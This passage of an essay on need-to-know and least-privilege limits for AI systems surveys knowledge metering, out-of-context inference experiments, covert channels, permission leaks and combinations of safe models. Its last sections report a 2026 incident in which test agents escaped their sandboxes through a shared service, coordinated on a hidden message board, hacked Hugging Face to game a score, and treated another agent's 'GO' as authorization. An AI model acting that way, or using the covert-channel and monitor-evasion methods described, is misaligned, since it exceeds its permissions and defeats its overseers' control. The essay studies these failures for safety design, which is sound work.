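2. Developers teach copies of this learner selected and audited material, so that each copy becomes a specialist in something like aircraft design. Drexler calls this control of inputs "knowledge metering".
3. The AI shrinks each specialist again, keeping only what its specialty needs. This can also take away its ability to learn more.
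4. Each task starts from the same saved copy, so a specialist carries nothing over from one task to the next.

The first step removes facts because they take up space and a good learner can acquire them later. A dictionary, for example, is bulky and easy to teach. Drexler expects the shrinking to remove plans too, since a plan for acting in the outside world depends on many specific facts that a general learner doesn't need. If an AI had hidden a plan inside a useful structure, the rewriting could replace that structure with a simpler one, even if nobody understood the original. But he assumes that developers can start from an early version that isn't working against them.

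Metering lets developers rule out some knowledge without examining the weights. A system that has never received a word of Chinese doesn't know the vocabulary, because it couldn't guess the words from anything else it learns. But many facts follow from others. Drexler concedes that, for informal knowledge of the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer.

Computer security avoids this problem by keeping the right kind of secret. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of a system's design, only on their lacking a key or password. A good password is random, so nothing else an attacker knows helps in guessing it. If $S$ is the withheld information and $K$ is everything the system may know, a good password satisfies

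$$I(S; K) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used for unlearning. Most facts about nature don't satisfy this condition. They may still be safe for a while, because a fact can follow from what a system knows and yet take too much work to derive. But that protection weakens as the system gets better at reasoning, even if its information stays the same.

The salary example also explains the purpose of Drexler's fourth step. A system that loses the first average before it receives the second can't subtract one from the other. It can still combine everything it receives within one task, and Drexler notes that some tasks contain information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He would allow some lasting memory in a restricted form, such as a catalog of successful designs.

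Today's language models don't fit this plan well. They can learn a new task from a few examples largely because they were trained on an enormous range of text, and that training also gives them the facts Drexler wanted to leave out.

### Domaining

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) challenged readers to write a better list of principles for a limited AI than the one he was preparing for an online novel. (A corrigible AI is roughly one that doesn't resist correction by people who built it imperfectly.) In the novel, a civilization works out these principles in advance, in case it ever has to build such an AI in a hurry.

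The finished list, reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, includes a principle called "domaining". It requires the AI to figure out only what it needs to know to understand its task. Ideally, the AI would also think about different subjects separately and confine most of its searches to one subject, because many threats come from reasoning across subjects. For instance, an AI working out how to build a tool for manipulating molecules should not reason about its operators at the same time.

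Drexler's metering controls what goes into a system, while domaining also restricts what the system works out for itself. Domaining would address the inference problem directly, but the list doesn't explain how to build an AI that stays within such limits. A reference monitor can't enforce domaining, because a model can reach a conclusion without sending a request.

One reader who took up Yudkowsky's challenge proposed a more conventional control. Operators would give the AI a package of material relevant to its problem, and it would need their approval for each further item, as staff on a company's secret project do. The reader argued that no intelligence can work out everything from first principles, because human supply chains and factories are full of arbitrary arrangements. This is similar to Drexler's point about vocabulary, and it is a good reason to think that this control could keep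 some facts even from a very capable system. Another reader warned that leaving something out of an AI's picture of the world can be fragile, because an AI that lacks information has a reason to seek it.

### Models that reconstruct a withheld fact

Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) tested whether a language model could infer a fact that no single training document contained. They gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between these renamed cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. They used 5,045 examples for each renamed city and added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't just match them to memorized figures.

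In principle, a few distances are enough to locate the unknown city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around a known city, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third can show which is correct. None of the training examples named the city or asked which country it was in.

When asked which city the name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use the fact. When asked to choose a typical food from the unknown city, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent. It did this without writing out any reasoning.

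GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them and didn't let it reason step by step. The trained model had therefore probably inferred the city during training, not when it answered the question. A developer would find this inference hard to notice because it doesn't appear in the training documents and may not appear in the model's answers.

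Another experiment required the models to combine far more evidence. Each model trained on flips of one coin, which came up heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often failed to state the right figure, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave 80 percent a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

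GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. This suggests that more capable models may be better at reconstructing withheld facts, although the two models may have differed in more than size. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences. The experiment also gave the models thousands of relevant examples and little else, while real training data contains far fewer hints about any one fact, mixed with much irrelevant text. And the model only had to connect a new name to Paris, a city it already knew, whereas withholding a laboratory method is meant to keep the model from knowing the method at all.

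Later experiments found that models draw other kinds of conclusions from their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. When asked about themselves, they could sometimes report that they were risky, although no training example had described them that way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give bird names from the 19th century and began to behave in other ways as if it were living in that century.

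Decoys like Groves's "yttrium" may not protect a secret well from a model that can compare sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on reliable and unreliable sources, along with examples that agreed with the reliable ones. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources. False information in the training text might similarly have little effect if the rest of the text contradicts it.

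The filtering experiments are more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models evidently couldn't reconstruct the missing biology from the rest of their training text, though they were much smaller than frontier models. Skills may be easier to reconstruct, as the chess models trained without checks suggest. A developer could therefore reasonably expect need-to-know rules to work better for a precise laboratory detail than for a general skill.

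### Information in the prompt

Filtering the training data doesn't control what a model receives later. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use biology that someone put in the prompt, and a search tool can bring in such information without anyone deliberately supplying it. If a filtered model can search the open web, an access list for its search tool may matter as much as the filter. Even with an access list, the model may be able to combine several permitted pages into a conclusion that none of them contains.

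Telling a model to ignore information it has already received is a weak substitute for withholding it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that models playing characters in a scene often gave a character facts that the character couldn't know. One attempted remedy was to have the model list what the character could perceive, then answer only from that list. But in 39 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the test, six models listed speech that the character hadn't heard.

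Changing the input worked much better. The researchers used software that tracked what each character had access to, and replaced every hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". In the models with public weights, average net use of the hidden facts fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero, and the models still used the permitted facts as much as before.

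In a smaller comparison, the researchers deleted each hidden event entirely. This also stopped the leak, but the characters then mentioned what they should have seen in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the partial description remained. A need-to-know rule therefore works better if it can withhold small parts of a document, as Rathi and Radford's token filtering did. Their task and the role-playing task were both easier than most real cases because someone could specify in advance what to hide.

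### The cost of ignorance

Withholding information about a hazard from the people who handle it can be dangerous. Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls such a case from his time on the Manhattan Project. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution without special care. Senior people at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and they believed the plant would never hold enough for an accident. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium in solution to start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation.

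The army wanted to keep the plant's staff ignorant of how a bomb worked. When Feynman went to inspect the plant, he found large stores of material on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè hadn't noticed. He argued that the staff couldn't follow safety rules unless they understood the reasons for them. On Oppenheimer's advice, he said that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The army gave way, Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the plant's engineers changed its design.

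Secrecy also slowed work down. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission and told them, they began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. The group had finished three problems in the previous nine months, and it finished nine in the next three. Part of the improvement came from running several problems through the machines at once, so learning the purpose of the work may not account for all of it.

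The army misjudged what the staff at Oak Ridge needed to know. They needed to know about neutrons to run the plant safely, but not how to design a bomb, so these stories don't show that need-to-know was a bad rule. The 2004 report of the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, made a deeper criticism. Need-to-know assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, but an intelligence analyst often can't tell which colleague has the information that would make sense of their own.

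In August 2001, for example, FBI intelligence staff were looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. An agent investigating an earlier attack asked to join the search, but colleagues told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases didn't allow it. The commission concluded that those colleagues had misunderstood the rules. It recommended giving agencies incentives to share information, although wider sharing also gives a spy or a careless employee more to leak.

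Like the workers at Oak Ridge, an AI can lack knowledge it needs to work safely. A chemistry assistant that doesn't know which mixtures produce poisonous gas can't warn a user who is about to make one. A writer replying to Yudkowsky's challenge pointed out that an AI also has to reason about the world outside its own small part to avoid affecting it by accident. This conflicts with restricting what the AI thinks about, so the writer suggested choosing problems where the conflict doesn't arise, or having the AI stop and report an informative error when it does.

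By 2019 Drexler was giving more weight to the benefits of knowledge. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that broad knowledge of the world can help an AI perform a limited task safely. A translator has to know something about law, medicine and everyday life to choose the right words, but its job is still only to translate. On this view, an AI's purpose and how it operates may matter more to safety than how much it knows. The argument is strongest for systems without aims of their own. If a model is misaligned, knowledge that helps it avoid harming people may also help it deceive them.

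How to balance these risks depends on what the information is for. Leaving virology out of a model that designs bridges would barely affect its work, and the model probably can't reconstruct the details from engineering textbooks. But a model that reviews laboratory safety needs virology to do its job. Information about people is harder to classify, because an assistant needs some understanding of its users to help them, and a misaligned one could use the same understanding to manipulate them.

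One possible compromise on Yudkowsky's list is to give a separate checker more freedom to think than the part that designs solutions. The designer might plan only one day ahead, while the checker tests whether the plan would have effects over the next year. The checker answers only yes or no, and the designer must not use the answers to shape its solutions. Otherwise, the designer could keep revising a plan until the checker approved it, learning a little about what the checker knows from each answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities.

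## When an AI can achieve more than its permissions suggest

The designer on Yudkowsky's list has no permission to see the checker's reasoning, but it can learn something about it from the checker's answers. Programs can also have indirect effects. For example, an airline's booking program might be allowed only to write to one file. A mail program reads that file every minute and sends any messages it finds. The booking program has no permission to send mail, but it can email anyone by writing to the file.

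### Permission and authority

Security researchers describe this as the difference between a program's permissions and its authority. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro objected that earlier analyses of access control looked only at how a system arranges its permissions. Miller gave a fuller account in *Robust Composition* (2006), where a program's authority covers everything its permissions let it do directly and every effect it can cause through other programs, provided they all stay within the system's rules.

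Even if the booking program's permissions stay the same, its authority depends on how the mail program behaves. If the mail program sends only a standard notice to the passenger whose booking number is in the file, the booking program can choose who gets a notice and when. If the mail program sends any text to any address, the booking program can write to journalists in the airline's name. If the mail program is a helpful language model, text in the file might lead it to attach a passenger list.

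Calculating a program's exact authority is usually impractical, because it depends on what other programs will do. Analysts can instead calculate a larger set that is sure to contain it:

$$\text{actual authority} \subseteq \text{bound from permissions and known behavior} \subseteq \text{bound from permissions alone}$$

If an effect is missing from either of the larger sets, the program can't cause it. The widest bound assumes that every program does everything it is permitted to do, so it rules out many arrangements that are safe. An auditor who has read the mail program's code and knows that it sends only standard notices can use the tighter bound. If a language model sends the mail instead, the auditor has no such code to read and may have to use the widest bound.

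Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's rule calls for the least permission or the least authority, and considers the difference enormous. For example, a coding agent with permission to run a project's tests can also run any code that the tests load, including code that an attacker has put into the project. Bouras and colleagues, who built a guard for coding agents, therefore recommend running such commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can reach.

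What a holder can achieve with its permissions also depends on its skill. An ordinary booking program uses very little of its authority because it only writes the notices its programmers planned. A capable model with the same permissions might work out which message would make a particular reader reset a password. Greater skill lets the holder use more of what lies within Miller's widest bound, without changing that bound or the permissions.

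Some of the effects may also occur outside the computer. *PoMP and Circumstance*, a forum post on minimal privilege, points out that control over a digital system can lead to control over a physical one, that an AI can pretend to be human, and that many people will follow an AI's instructions. The permission table doesn't list those people or what an AI could do through them.

### Channels that nobody planned

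Indirect effects are especially hard to control when a program passes on information through something not designed for communication. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't send the data back to the program's owner. A leak may leave no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers.

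Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others are harder to spot. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the confined program can encode a few bits of data in the amount. It can also use a safety feature that stops one program from changing a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to write to the file, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. Banning the confined program from writing wouldn't prevent this, because it only reads the file.

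A program can signal to a second program by varying how hard it works the machine, while the second program measures its own slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information. The signal may be faint, but the sender can repeat it until the message gets through. At one bit per minute, sending a 128-bit secret key would take a little over two hours.

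Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop these leaks, but it would also prevent the program from even reading a file, which requires a call to the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule. A confined program must keep no memory between uses, and it may call only programs that the customer trusts not to leak or that are themselves confined. For the remaining channels, the customer fixes the permitted signal in advance, for instance by agreeing on the bill, and the operating system enforces it. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can just limit its rate.

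Lampson presented a plausible argument supported by examples, not a theorem. He thought a trusted operating system could block every channel once someone had listed them all, but doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. His argument applies directly to AI agents because they run on ordinary computers. The comparison between the bill and an AI's answers is only an analogy, but a useful one. An operator can restrict the form of the answers but can't forbid them entirely without making the AI useless.

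### Whether a permission can ever leak

Even without hidden channels, it may be impossible to tell whether a permission will eventually reach someone who shouldn't have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems with an access table and a fixed set of commands for changing it. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user permission to read it. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell of the table that didn't contain it before. Before checking for possible leaks, the analyst removes any users who could pass on the permission but are trusted not to.

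They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. The proof turns an access table into a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Each row and column stands for one cell of the tape. Suppose the tape reads A, B, C, D and the machine is at the second cell, in a state called *q*:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
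|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cell 1** | A | own | | |
| **Cell 2** | | B, *q* | own | |
| **Cell 3** | | | C | own |
| **Cell 4** | | | | D, end |

The letters and states are permissions that a cell holds over itself, and "own" records which cell comes next. Suppose the machine is in state *q* and reads B in the second cell, and the rule for that case is to replace B with E, move left and switch to state *p*. The matching command deletes B and *q* from the second diagonal entry, puts E there, and adds *p* to the first. Other commands carry out the remaining rules and extend the table when the machine needs more tape.

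The permission that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

The question has an answer in more restricted systems. If every command makes only one change to the table, the shortest sequence that leads to a leak has a limited length:

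$$m \leq g(|S|+1)(|O|+1)+1$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps, $g$ is the number of kinds of permission, and $|S|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. With 5 kinds of permission, 10 subjects and 100 objects, the limit is 5,556 steps, so a computer could in principle check every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard this restricted problem is.

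Such systems are too simple to be realistic, but according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder soon described a more encouraging case. In their 1976 system, the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. The theorem that Harrison and his colleagues published in 1976 shows that designers can easily write rules that make it impossible to decide whether a permission will leak. Miller complains that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide this. Harrison and his colleagues wrote that their result shouldn't discourage people from verifying operating systems.

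The theorem applies directly to AI agents that create other agents and pass permissions to them, if the rules for doing so are flexible enough. Designers can avoid the difficulty by choosing simpler rules, such as CapScope's fixed upper limit, which holds no matter how many times agents delegate. The theorem is only an analogy for a model's abilities, because a model doesn't learn chemistry by running a command that adds an entry to a table.

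*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result about agents that can run any program. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do something dangerous requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which no algorithm can do in every case. Limiting memory and running time makes the problem solvable, but solving it can still take an impractical amount of computing.

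This rules out a test that classifies every agent correctly, but not a cautious test that approves some agents and rejects any it can't verify, much as Miller's bounds do. An operator can also choose an agent simple enough to be proved safe, although it may be less useful.

### Limited systems in combination

Checking each system separately can miss what several of them can do together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that often complied but lacked skill. Someone misusing them can give the easy, harmful part of a job to the weak model and the difficult, harmless part to the strong one, which never receives a request it would refuse.

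One test asked for working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. It used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone. Combining it with openly available models gave these success rates:

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
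| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Splitting the job into two steps for a single model didn't produce the same improvement, so the gain came from combining models. The gain varied greatly between pairs. Another language model judged whether the programs worked. All these models are now old, but using a stronger model for either half of the pair usually raised the success rate, so the problem is unlikely to have disappeared as models improved.

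Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to its smallest form. Suppose one agent can read private files and another can send mail. Call these functions $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let $f$ stand for sending private files to an outsider, which requires both. If $\mathrm{cl}$ means everything that a set of functions makes possible, then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

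Each agent alone passes a safety check that looks for $f$, but the pair would fail it. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6 percent included a step that needed more than one earlier result. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, but they show that tools often make something possible only in combination.

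A computer can quickly work out everything a group of agents could do if it has a complete list of which functions combine to produce which results. An administrator could write much of that list for tools such as mail and file storage, but nobody could write it for the abilities of two language models. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes the same gap in the vetting of add-on skills for agents. Every skill in a safe combination is safe, but skills that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

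One remedy is to keep restrictions attached to data as it moves between tools. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a guard against what it calls "permission laundering", in which a series of permitted tool calls together does something forbidden. An agent might have permission to read a private report, summarize it and send mail. Under ChainCaps, the report carries a limit on where its contents may go, and the summary inherits that limit. If the limit doesn't allow outside mail, the guard blocks the agent from mailing the summary outside. Data can lose permissions as it passes from tool to tool but can't gain any unless someone issues a signed, single-use exception. CaMeL's tags serve a similar purpose.

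The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and ChainCaps identifies the quality of those descriptions as the main obstacle to using the system. The guarantee also doesn't cover Lampson's covert channels or information that passes through a model's hidden internal state. Bouras and colleagues admit a similar gap in CapScope, where an agent allowed to read one file and write another can still move data between them.

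### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, from communicating with one another. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

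Agents got around both protections by using that service to leave notes for each other and to reach the internet. The first note dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the security response in July didn't know about the message board. After heavy use by the agents caused an outage, the responders rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

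Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Others gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' conduct for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board, all in separate sandboxes. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the earlier notes and the later attack on OpenAI's cluster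 rests largely on the company's own investigation.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

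This arrangement broke Lampson's rule about calls to other programs, because the confined agents could call a service that was neither confined nor secure enough to trust. The service also had a memory, so one agent could continue where another had stopped, even though OpenAI had set them separate tasks. According to OpenAI, pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one of them alone.

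Only part of this was a difference between permission and authority in Miller's sense. An agent that leaves a note in shared storage may be staying within the system's rules, but the agents also got around those rules by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software. Miller's bounds assume that the underlying system enforces its rules correctly, so they don't cover programs that can break those rules.

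Some agents also mistook messages from other agents for permission. One recognized that it had no authorization to attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as approval and continued, although the second agent had no right to approve the attack. Other agents with access to the same message board refused to take part, and some called the activity unethical.

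OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It later found that the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test, and estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked.

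### Limiting ability and limiting access

The test was meant to measure the model's hacking skills, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the break-in by removing them. It had to rely on restricting the agents' environment. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that what an AI can do depends on its abilities and its environment, and that developers can restrict either. He divides restrictions on the environment into oversight and fixed barriers. Oversight means detecting bad behavior and responding to it, as prison guards do, while fixed barriers are like the bars of a prison.

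Limits on access can't fully replace limits on ability, because how well a barrier holds depends on the skill of the agent it contains. A sandbox with ten undiscovered flaws may contain an agent that can't find any of them but fail to contain one that finds two. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty with very advanced AI, which might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognize as dangerous even while watching them. Designing an environment that blocks those strategies would probably require help from AI systems that are better than people at designing such environments, and developers would have to be able to trust those systems.

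Oversight has practical limits too. Suppose reviewers check a random fraction $r$ of an AI's actions, and the AI needs $k$ actions to do something harmful. The chance that they check none of those actions is

$$(1-r)^k$$

If reviewers check 10 percent of actions at random and the AI needs three actions to cause harm, the chance that they check none of the three is about 73 percent. Checking every action would solve this problem only if the reviewers could recognize a harmful action and respond before the AI had finished.

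Limits on ability also can't replace limits on access. An agent with no hacking skills but full control of a payroll system can erase it with one mistaken command. An agent may also get abilities it lacks from another model, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest, or from its prompt, as the filtered models did with biology. A limit on ability therefore depends on limits on access. Carlsmith adds that if the goal is a superintelligence, its abilities can be restricted only so far, because a superintelligence by definition far exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

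Carlsmith is most hopeful about using both kinds of limit on AI systems that are useful for safety research but not yet superintelligent. Weaker systems have fewer ways around a barrier, and people are more likely to notice when a system tries one. Carlsmith doesn't expect such limits to be enough for a superintelligence and thinks developers would also need a mature science of giving AI systems safe motivations.

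How much a partial limit helps also depends on whether it has to stop accidents or an adversary. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with accidents. Suppose an agent has ten permissions, each with a 1 percent chance per year of being used by mistake to wipe a database, which would cost 100,000 dollars. The expected loss is about 10,000 dollars a year, and taking away nine of the permissions reduces it to 1,000. But an agent that wants to wipe the database needs only one permission, so the loss is still 100,000 dollars. Removing the nine still helps against that agent, because the operator has one route to watch instead of ten.

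An adversarial AI might hide an ability from testers, and it might also interfere with the checks in other ways. Carlsmith warns that AI reviewers could approve each other's harmful actions. The confined program Lampson described in 1973 was also an adversary working within its limits, but its programmer had to plan the leak in advance. OpenAI's agents found their channels while working, and hundreds of other agents learned to use those channels without prior arrangement.

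Those agents were apparently trying to get a better score, not to harm OpenAI, but they searched for gaps in their confinement as persistently as an attacker would. A developer who expects only accidents from a model without hostile aims could therefore set its limits too loosely.
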